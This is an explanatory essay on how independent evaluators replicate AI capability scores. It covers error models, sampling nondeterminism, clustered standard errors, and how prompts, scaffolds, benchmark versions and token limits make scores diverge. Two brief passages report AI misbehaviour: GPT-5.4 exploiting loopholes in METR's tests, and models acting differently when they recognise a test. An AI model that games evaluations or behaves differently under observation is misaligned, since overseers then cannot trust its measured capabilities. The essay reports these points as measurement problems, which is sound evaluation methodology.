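# Independent Replication of AI Capability Evaluations by Multiple Evaluators

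## Several evaluators, one AI system: terms and sources of error

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering chemistry questions or repairing faulty programs, decides which attempts succeeded, and reports a score. In an independent replication, a different evaluator tests the same model for the same ability so that readers can compare the two results. Independent replication is still rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that many people reuse.

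A second result is useful because a score depends on the tester as well as the model. Testers word questions differently, give the model different tools and amounts of time, and disagree about what counts as a success. Comparing two testers' scores reveals some of the resulting errors, but adding more testers doesn't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

### From a question to a score

In a benchmark of 200 programming problems, each problem is one item. The evaluator (the organisation or team that runs the test and reports the result) turns the item into a prompt and sends it to the model. Each attempt by the model is a run. Exam-style questions require little more than this, but many current tests concern agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. An agent needs additional software, called a scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands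 it writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step, until the model finishes or the budget runs out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for much the same thing.

When the model has finished, a grader decides whether the output counts as a success. The grader can be a program that runs the model's code against hidden tests, a human expert, or a second language model that follows a marking scheme. The evaluator then combines the verdicts into one number, usually the share of items solved. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the grader from the annotator, who sets the correct answers beforehand. If several evaluators use the same benchmark, they all inherit the mistakes in its answer key, even if each uses a different grader.

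Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get good performance out of the model, such as by rewording prompts, letting the model reason for longer, or supplying better tools. Mistakes in elicitation can make scores too low or too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union cooperate. It warns that weak elicitation hides abilities the model has, and that an evaluator who tunes prompts on the same items it later reports will fit the prompts to those items. The guide recommends setting aside some of the items, 20 to 30% as a rule of thumb, and not using them until tuning is finished.

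Results from developers testing their own models are first-party, and results from anyone else are third-party. Third parties include government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, and university groups.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Calling a score biased requires saying what it should have been. For AI models there are at least two candidates, the best performance anyone could get from the model and the performance an ordinary user gets, and these can differ widely. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens and one who uses 100 million will therefore publish different scores.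 They may both be right if the first wanted to know what a casual attacker could do and the second what a well-funded one could.

The definition of the target must also specify what counts as success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the test. Without those successes, METR's own estimate fell by about half, to about 6 hours.

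A benchmark score can be used to measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on all questions of the kind). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

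Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators seldom state theirs. Most implicitly equate capability with average success over the test items. Item response theory, which exam boards use, accounts for how hard each item is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, so two models with the same average can receive different ability estimates.

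### The error model

The oldest model of test scores, classical test theory, has two parts: a true score, and a random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson object that AI systems do not behave this way. The wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context can each push performance in a consistent direction, and a consistent push does not average out. With several evaluators in play, it helps to sort these pushes by who shares them:

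$$Y_{emr} = T_m + B_m + H_e + I_{em} + \varepsilon_{emr}$$

$Y_{emr}$ is the score evaluator $e$ gets for model $m$ in run $r$, and $T_m$ is the model's true capability, for whatever target the evaluators have agreed on.

$B_m$ is the shared bias, an error common to all evaluators of that model. Time pressure is a likely source. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. If the target is the model's best performance, such time pressure will tend to lower all the outside scores.

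$H_e$ is the house effect, the consistent amount by which one evaluator's scores lie above or below the average of all evaluators, whichever model it tests. The term comes from opinion polling. House effects average zero by definition, because any error common to all evaluators is counted in the shared bias. $I_{em}$ is an extra term specific to this pairing of evaluator and model. For example, an evaluator's scaffold may suit one developer's models but work poorly with another's.

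*OPOR-Bench* (2025) gives a small example of both house effects and evaluator-with-model terms, if two grading models count as two evaluators. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded identical reports, and their average scores were 4.02 and 3.62. The midpoint is 3.82, so the house effects are +0.20 and −0.20. Each model also graded its own reports. The bias toward its own reports was +0.03 points for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.02 for GPT-4o, so the evaluator-with-model terms are much smaller than the house effects. *OPOR-Bench* takes this as a sign that the graders are highly objective. That seems too generous, since a grader can apply the same standard to every author's reports and still score them all too high.

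The last term, $\varepsilon_{emr}$, is random error, which changes from run to run. Averaging over more runs by the same evaluator shrinks only this term. Averaging over evaluators also shrinks the house effects and the evaluator-with-model terms, but neither kind of averaging reduces the shared bias.

The error that comes from which test items happen to be chosen is random if every evaluator draws its own items. If they all use one benchmark, they all have the same error, which is a shared bias when the goal is to estimate generalized accuracy.

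The stable terms matter in practice. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined three language models' grades of 141 model responses to safety prompts. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Messing also showed by simulation that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less and less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a value that the choice of grader and prompt has shifted. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model that splits scores by system, item, grader and run: adding items does not reduce one component of the error. Its design has three runs per combination, because a single run would not be enough to separate the interaction of system, item and grader from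 random error.

### Four ways of testing again

| Kind | Who tests | Code and settings | Items | Errors that can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | the same evaluator | the same | the same | random error |
| Reproduction | another evaluator | the first evaluator's | the same | random error, slips in running the test |
| Replication | another evaluator | its own | usually the same | also house effects and evaluator-with-model terms |
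| Conceptual replication | another evaluator | its own | different items or a different method | also biases that came with the old items or method |

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil language model, has a good example of repetition. The developers had a larger model, Kimi K3, grade the same file of replies to 100 prompts four times, and it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 replies usable. The replies were the same each time, so the eleven-point spread came entirely from the grading. If another laboratory used the same file, grader and instructions and got counts in that range, it would have reproduced the result.

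The comparison of Mistral 7B with rival models is an example of replication. Its developers ran the rivals through their own pipeline instead of copying the published scores, which produced a second measurement of each rival. A copied score adds no new measurement, however many reports it appears in. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models and found that eight reran all the comparison models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores.

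In a conceptual replication, one evaluator might conclude from a written exam that a model knows enough to help a hacker, and another might check that conclusion by having the model try to hack a simulated network. This can catch a flaw in the exam that would affect everyone who used it. But if the two results differ, somebody still has to find out whether one of them is wrong or whether the two tests require different abilities.

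Other fields use these words differently, sometimes with the meanings reversed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives badges to papers whose results other groups have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage outside computing, but did not change existing badges. A "replicated" badge from 2019, like a "reproduced" badge today, therefore means that an independent group got the result with the authors' own materials.

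The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility, which involves the original data and code, from replicability, which involves new data. The distinction is less clear for AI, where "data" could mean the questions or the model's answers. A laboratory that runs another laboratory's code on the same questions reuses the original data in the first sense but collects new data in the second.

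### What another evaluator adds

"Independent" has two meanings here, which people confuse. Organisational independence concerns who owns and staffs the evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the evaluator's freedom to use its own judgement and publish its findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. That freedom is often partial. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, already has another business relationship with the developer.

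Two evaluators are statistically independent if learning that one's score was too high does not change the probability that the other's was too. Separate ownership does not guarantee this. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own agent software. This guards against weak elicitation, but it also gives every evaluator the same scaffold, including its flaws. Adan and colleagues found that in the joint tests by government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, so a report listing many participants can depend on the infrastructure of a few. Conversely, two teams inside one company may make nearly unrelated errors if they write their own code and questions.

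So what does a second evaluator, or a fifth, add that more runs by the first would not? Subtract one evaluator's score for a model from another's:

$$Y_{1m} - Y_{2m} = (H_1 - H_2) + (I_{1m} - I_{2m}) + \text{random error}$$

The first evaluator could not have found this difference alone, because all its runs include the same $H_1$ and $I_{1m}$. With only one model, the two evaluators cannot distinguish a house effect from an evaluator-with-model term, so they need other models that both have tested. The subtraction also cancels any bias they share, along with the true capability, so the two evaluators can report the same score and both be wrong by ten points.

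Their average improves as well. For $E$ evaluators with unrelated errors and $N$ runs each, the typical error of the average, leaving shared bias aside, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_I^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{E N}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of one term. Some invented figures give a feel for it. Let house effects have a typical size of 3 points, evaluator-with-model terms 2, and the random error of a single run 6. One evaluator with one run is then typically off by 7 points. A hundred runs bring that down to 3.7, and a million would still leave 3.6. Two evaluators with fifty runs each get to 2.6, and five with twenty runs each to 1.7, for the same hundred runs in total. But if the five borrow so much code from one another that half the variance of their stable errors is common to all of them, the figure is 2.9, and two evaluators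 who had worked separately would have done better.

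## Why repeated runs of a model are not a random sample

An evaluator who runs a model ten times on 200 items has 2,000 answers but still only 200 items, much as a pollster who asks 200 people the same question on ten different days still has only 200 people. Averaging the runs removes some random error, but a model tends to solve or fail the same items each time, so the later runs may add little information. How much they add depends on where the variation between answers comes from.

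### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. $T$ is the temperature, which the evaluator can usually set. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

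*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a step at which the two most likely tokens were "know", with a probability of 49.75%, and "have", with 43.91%. If those are the probabilities at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of "know" to about 56%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

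The random picks come from a number generator that starts from a value called the seed, so the same seed should produce the same picks. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only one source of variation. The probabilities can also differ slightly between runs.

### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch and splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Repeating exactly the same batch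 gives exactly the same result, so Thinking Machines Lab argues that an often-blamed cause, the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish their work, plays almost no part.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, a second run of the same question on a different setup gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" this time, and the two answers diverged from that point.

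Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

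Outputs can differ in wording and still get the same score, so Yuan and colleagues also measured scores. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 setups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. That is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. These results are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and the variation nearly disappeared with 32-bit numbers. The experiments did not cover models much above 70 billion parameters, which might behave differently.

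This variation occurs between setups, so an evaluator who always uses the same chips and batches may never see it. Ten repetitions could then give ten identical scores, while a second evaluator using different chips could get a score that differs by several points.

Evaluators who reach a model through a company's API control none of these conditions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers from OpenAI's API diverged at a small number of token positions even when the seed was fixed. It also notes that the same openly downloadable model has performed differently when served by different companies, possibly because they use different prompt templates or compress the model differently. An API can also serve a different variant of the model than the one requested. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed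 that records both the model identifier requested and the one returned with each answer, so that evaluators can notice a substitution. Without such a record, an evaluator might average runs of two different models.

### Runs are clustered by item

Suppose a model has probability $p_i$ of solving item $i$. The between-item variance, $\sigma_B^2$, is the variance of these probabilities across items. The within-item variance, $\sigma_W^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and it measures how unpredictable the model is on a given item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the squared standard error of the mean score over $N$ items with $k$ runs each:

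$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Nk}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean and the true mean. The formula treats the $N$ items as a random sample from a large population of possible items, and the true mean here is the average over that population. The number of runs appears only in the second term, so extra runs cannot reduce the first.

Two models that both score 50% on 200 items can gain different amounts of precision from repeated runs. If the first solves each item half the time, its between-item variance is zero and its within-item variance is 0.25. If the second always solves the same half of the items and never solves the rest, its between-item variance is 0.25 and its within-item variance is zero. After one run, both scores have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or 3.5 points. Averaging ten runs on the same items reduces the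 standard error to 1.1 points for the first model but leaves it at 3.5 for the second.

Most real models fall somewhere between these two extremes. The middle row of the table uses an example from Miller in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Model scoring 50% on 200 items | 1 run | 2 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every item half the time | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
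| Chances spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Always solves half the items, never the rest | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three rows start at 3.5, so an evaluator cannot tell from a single run which kind of model they are testing. They need at least two runs per item to separate the two variances.

The usual mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 items as 2,000 independent answers. That gives a standard error of 1.1 points in every row, which for the last model is less than a third of the correct value. If the evaluator had run 2,000 different items once each, 1.1 would be correct for all three models. Answers to new items therefore reduce the error at least as much as the same number of answers from repeated runs, but someone has to write the new items.

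Items can also be clustered with each other. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, wrongly attributes this threefold increase to repeated runs.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove within-item variance, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at that temperature. On a true/false question that the model answers in one token, greedy decoding turns a 60% chance of the right answer into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure. This moves the model from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. Greedy decoding can also change the mean score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances of success are spread evenly between one third and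 100%.

For questions like these, Miller suggests reading the probability of the correct token directly, which removes the within-item variance without changing the temperature. This doesn't work if the model has to reason in writing first.

### When the items are fixed

The between-item term matters for generalized accuracy, the score on all items of the kind. For benchmark accuracy, the score on exactly these items, it drops out:

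$$SE^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Nk}$$

The standard error does not change for the model that solves every item half the time. For the model that always solves the same half of the items, it is now zero after a single run, because another run would give exactly the same score.

This matters when comparing two evaluators. Suppose the second model scores 50% with one evaluator and 53% with another. If both used the same 200 items, chance cannot explain the six-item gap, so something in their setups must differ. If each used its own 200 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of 3 points is unremarkable. Evaluators who share a benchmark should therefore compare their results item by item. Miller recommends the same for comparing two models. If the two models' scores vary equally across items and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results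 this way halves the variance of the difference.

Yuan and colleagues also ran models at temperature 0.7 on six setups and compared the averages. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, averages over 16 runs of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across setups, which they attribute largely to numerical precision. Ordinary sampling could account for most of that spread. With 30 problems, 16 runs and an assumed but plausible within-item variance of 0.1, the fixed-item formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points from sampling alone. When they averaged over 64 runs, the more precise 32-bit format showed the larger spread, 0.7 points against 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

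### How much runs vary in practice

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems, in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The temperature was 0.7. GPT-4 models changed their answers on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%.

They also calculated an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance that comes from stable differences between items. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 across models and conditions, with a mean of 0.68. The middle row of the table would have a correlation of one third, so most of these models showed stronger clustering.

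With a correlation of 0.68, the clustering formula predicts that going from one run to three reduces the standard error by about 11%. If all the answers were independent, the reduction would be 42%. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues measured a 5% reduction, from 2.88 points to 2.73. They describe this decline as roughly following the rule for independent runs, but that rule predicts the 42% reduction.

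In 10 of 12 comparisons, a ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in the opposite order from the three-run majority. Yet adding runs did not change any conclusion about whether a model differed significantly from the baseline. The models that swapped places probably had similar scores. The three-run majority is also an unreliable reference, since three new runs might produce another order.

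Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend two runs as an economical default, and mention that Epoch AI, a research organisation, often uses 8 to 16. Government institutes have compared five attempts with ten in their joint testing. No single number will suit every test, because the value of another run depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between runs.

The results for voice agents are very different. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on simulated phone calls about matters such as rebooking a flight, with five trials of each of 213 scenarios. For a subset of the systems, the paper also broke down the variance of each measure by source. On measures graded by a language model, differences between trials of the same scenario accounted for 40.4 to 80.4% of the variance, the grader for 5.5 to 37.5%, and differences between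 scenarios for 0 to 47.3%. Results varied more between trials than between scenarios, so repeated trials are well worth running here.

One of these systems, which combined GPT-5.4 with separate speech software, passed the accuracy criteria in 50% of trials. If it had a 50% chance of passing each trial of every scenario, it would be expected to pass at least one of five trials on 97% of scenarios. If it always passed half the scenarios and always failed the rest, that figure would be 50%. The actual figure was 81%, and the estimated chance of passing all five trials of a scenario was 22%.

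Much of the variation probably arises because a conversation can go differently at many steps. Bogavelli and colleagues interpret the variation as genuine behaviour of the voice agents. But the caller was also a language model, so some of the variation between trials must come from it, even though automatic checks removed calls in which it strayed from its instructions.

Graders also vary between runs. Grynets and colleagues describe a testbed that includes a system for translating database code from one product's language to another's. Even at temperature zero, a language model grading the translations changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items. Grading each output several times would average out some of this noise, but it would not correct a mistake the grader makes consistently.

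### Precise results around the wrong value

A prompt can shift a model's answers in the same direction in every run. Grynets and colleagues rewrote descriptions in the prompt of a system that sorts users' requests by intent. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one deployment, fell by 3.4 on a second and did not change on a third. Some of their comparisons used small samples or single runs, so chance may have contributed to these differences.

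Not every change of prompt has a measurable effect. In the mathematics study, the instruction to reason step by step made no clear difference, but the choice between English and Spanish did. An evaluator who uses only one prompt can't tell whether a different one would change the results.

Suppose an evaluator's prompt lowers a model's score by 4 points on 200 fixed items, and the within-item variance is 0.1. One run has a standard error of 2.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval contains the correct score about 57% of the time. After 25 runs, the standard error is 0.4 points and the interval almost never contains the correct score, because repetition makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Repetition also doesn't help when a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test.

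Some evaluators combine runs by majority vote, counting an item as solved if more than half the runs solved it. This can distort the result further. If a model has a 40% chance of solving an item, a majority vote counts it as solved 35% of the time with three runs, 25% with 11 runs, and 2% with 101 runs. With enough runs, the vote makes a likely failure almost certain, much as greedy decoding does for a true/false question.

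Voting on the answers themselves can work better. If 40% of the runs give the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered among many alternatives, the right answer still gets the most votes. But if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer gets the most votes, and adding runs makes this outcome more certain.

The same applies to votes among repeated gradings. If a grader wrongly passes a faulty answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three gradings will pass it 78% of the time. Voting changes nothing if the grader always gives the same verdict. Grynets and colleagues found an example in their own tests, which counted a translation as acceptable if the PostgreSQL database accepted the code. PostgreSQL accepts the body of a function without checking whether the things it refers to exist, so about 78% of the "ok" verdicts proved nothing, and repeating the check would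 have given the same verdicts.

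## Where evaluators' scores for the same model diverge

Measuring the effect of an evaluator's prompt, scaffold or marking rule requires testing the same model with different ones, and few people do this. Reuel and colleagues collected results for nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and only about 900 of these had scores from more than one party. Third-party evaluations are also uncommon in developers' technical reports. In November 2026, *The novelty exposed* counted eight reports out of 40 that included any. The criterion was lenient, since the report on Mistral 7B qualified by mentioning that "independent human evaluation was conducted". Language models did the counting, and no human had yet checked it.

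### How often two parties disagree

Reuel and colleagues flag a result as divergent when scores from different organisations differ by more than 5%. In June 2026, there were 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, and 94 of them (51.9%) were divergent. The share was 7.2% when counted by pairs of model and benchmark.

The paper treats the two figures as equivalent, but they cover very different sets of results. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro alone, 166 models had scores from two or more organisations, and only six diverged beyond the threshold. If all 166 were among the 181 groups, at most 21 groups could have diverged, far fewer than 51.9%. The 181 groups must therefore leave out most cases with several reporting parties, probably because the parties' results did not use the same metric. The 51.9% figure thus describes a small selection, while the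 7.2% figure probably counts many pairings as free of divergence when there was nothing to compare.

The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for random error. Suppose two evaluators with identical pipelines each run a model once, with a within-item variance of 0.1, and read the threshold as five points on a 100-point scale. Their scores would differ by more than that about half the time on a 30-problem test and about one time in ten on a 200-problem test. With 10,000 problems, this would practically never happen, but a real difference of three points would go unflagged.

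Some flagged gaps may be between different models. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, from 1 to 90 billion parameters. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can also merge two benchmarks with similar names, which inflates divergence, or split one benchmark in two, which hides a comparison. Copied scores make divergence look smaller, because two organisations that publish the same measurement appear to agree.

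Other gaps are hard to dismiss. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and chance cannot produce a 14-point gap on 500 problems. The data are evidence that large disagreements are common in one small group of comparable results. Nobody picked these models and benchmarks at random, so we can't conclude that half of all published scores would fail a retest.

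Published records seldom show why scores differ. In 96.5% of cases, they lack the temperature, the maximum output length or both. For 180 pairings with results from both the developer and a third party, third parties filled in 16.6% of these basic fields on average, and developers filled in none. To find out which choices matter, evaluators have to vary them and rerun the test.

### Benchmark version

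SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and runs hidden tests on the code it writes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a subset of 500 problems that human annotators had judged sound, which the company and the benchmark's creators released in 2024. GPT-4o, using a scaffold called Agentless, solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the subset. If an evaluator writes only "SWE-bench", readers can't tell which set was used, and in this case the choice roughly doubled the score.

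Evaluators do not always use all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving problems out raises the score if they would otherwise count as failures. For example, a model that solves 75% of 477 problems would score 71.6% out of 500. The effect is much smaller if the omitted problems are ordinary ones that run properly elsewhere. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

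### Prompts and sampling settings

Test settings vary even on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, which leaves evaluators few choices of setup. Epoch AI compared four widely used software packages for running the benchmark and found that each worded the prompt differently. Their default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

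Epoch AI does not consider these differences significant, given so few questions. It also observes that scores varied by about as much when the implementation stayed the same, which is more persuasive because all the settings used the same questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the prompt raises or lowers scores, and it can't rule out an effect of a point or two.

Models that follow instructions less reliably can lose nearly all of their score because of a badly written prompt. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, from GPT-5.4 to specialised models with 8 billion parameters. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, shows the answer format with a placeholder where the answer letter should go. Two models returned mostly empty answers, one copied the placeholder, and one continued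 writing the instructions. These four scored up to 90.9 points below the other models. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

A second obstacle to reproducing CyberMetric's results is that its paper specifies a temperature of 1, but the released code effectively uses greedy decoding. An evaluator who followed the paper and one who ran the code would both believe they had run the same test. For Primus-Merged, one of the small cybersecurity models, this discrepancy changed the score by 40 points, and 274 of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

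### The scaffold

When evaluators test a model as an agent, they also choose its scaffold, which determines what tools the model has and what it can remember. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a separate review of the benchmark, Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do. Two older scores make that plausible, since OpenAI reported 48.9% for o1 with the Agentless scaffold, about 16 points more than for GPT-4o with the same scaffold, which is roughly as much as a better scaffold added.

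An outside test of o1 produced a larger gap. In January 2025, The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general* reported that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron had got only about 30% with the OpenHands scaffold, 19 points below the result with Agentless. That gap is far larger than chance would produce on 500 problems. Agentless leads the model through fixed steps, while OpenHands lets it decide how to proceed.

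Cuadron suspected that the fixed steps favour models that have memorised solutions. Other possible explanations are that o1 was poor at organising open-ended work or that OpenHands suited it badly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least half the problems with OpenHands, so the scaffold did not lower every model's score. This suggests that the difference depends on the combination of evaluator and model more than on a house effect, but confirming that would require scores for several models with both scaffolds.

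ARC Prize, a non-profit, has run one model with two scaffolds itself. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, by the amount of reasoning requested from the model:

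| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The scaffolds' scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so adding a constant to one column would not produce the other. An evaluator with only the Standard scaffold would conclude that Astra's performance depends heavily on reasoning effort, while one with only the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters.

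OpenAI had argued for such a change two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support its argument.

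Whether the lower scores are too low depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. ARC Prize wants to compare models under one minimal interface, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage without help from its provider. OpenAI wants tests to match the way people use its products. Epoch AI describes a similar trade-off for coding. A standard scaffold makes models comparable, but measuring the best available performance requires using leading products such as Claude Code. Tailoring the scaffold to each model risks overfitting the scaffold to the test.

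Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard scaffold. With the Standard scaffold for both, Astra's score is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Token and time limits

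A limit that stops a model before it finishes usually lowers its score, as in the AI Security Institute's hacking test. This also happens on short questions when the limit is very small.

SecEval, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, limits answers to five tokens. Berriche and colleagues accessed GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which doesn't accept a limit below 16, so it rejected every request. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

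A stop sequence is a string of characters that ends a model's output as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench uses a line break. That works for a model that answers immediately, but Qwen3.6 reasons first and wrote a line break before reaching an answer. The auditors removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning and stripped the reasoning out before marking, and these three changes together raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

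Epoch AI limits its agents on SWE-bench Verified to 2 million tokens, not counting cached text that the model rereads. It reports that models reach the limit only in abnormal cases, such as endless loops. In February 2026 it revised its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three at once, the size of each effect is unknown. Its main graph now shows only results from the new version, since mixing them with older ones would make newly tested models look better than they are.

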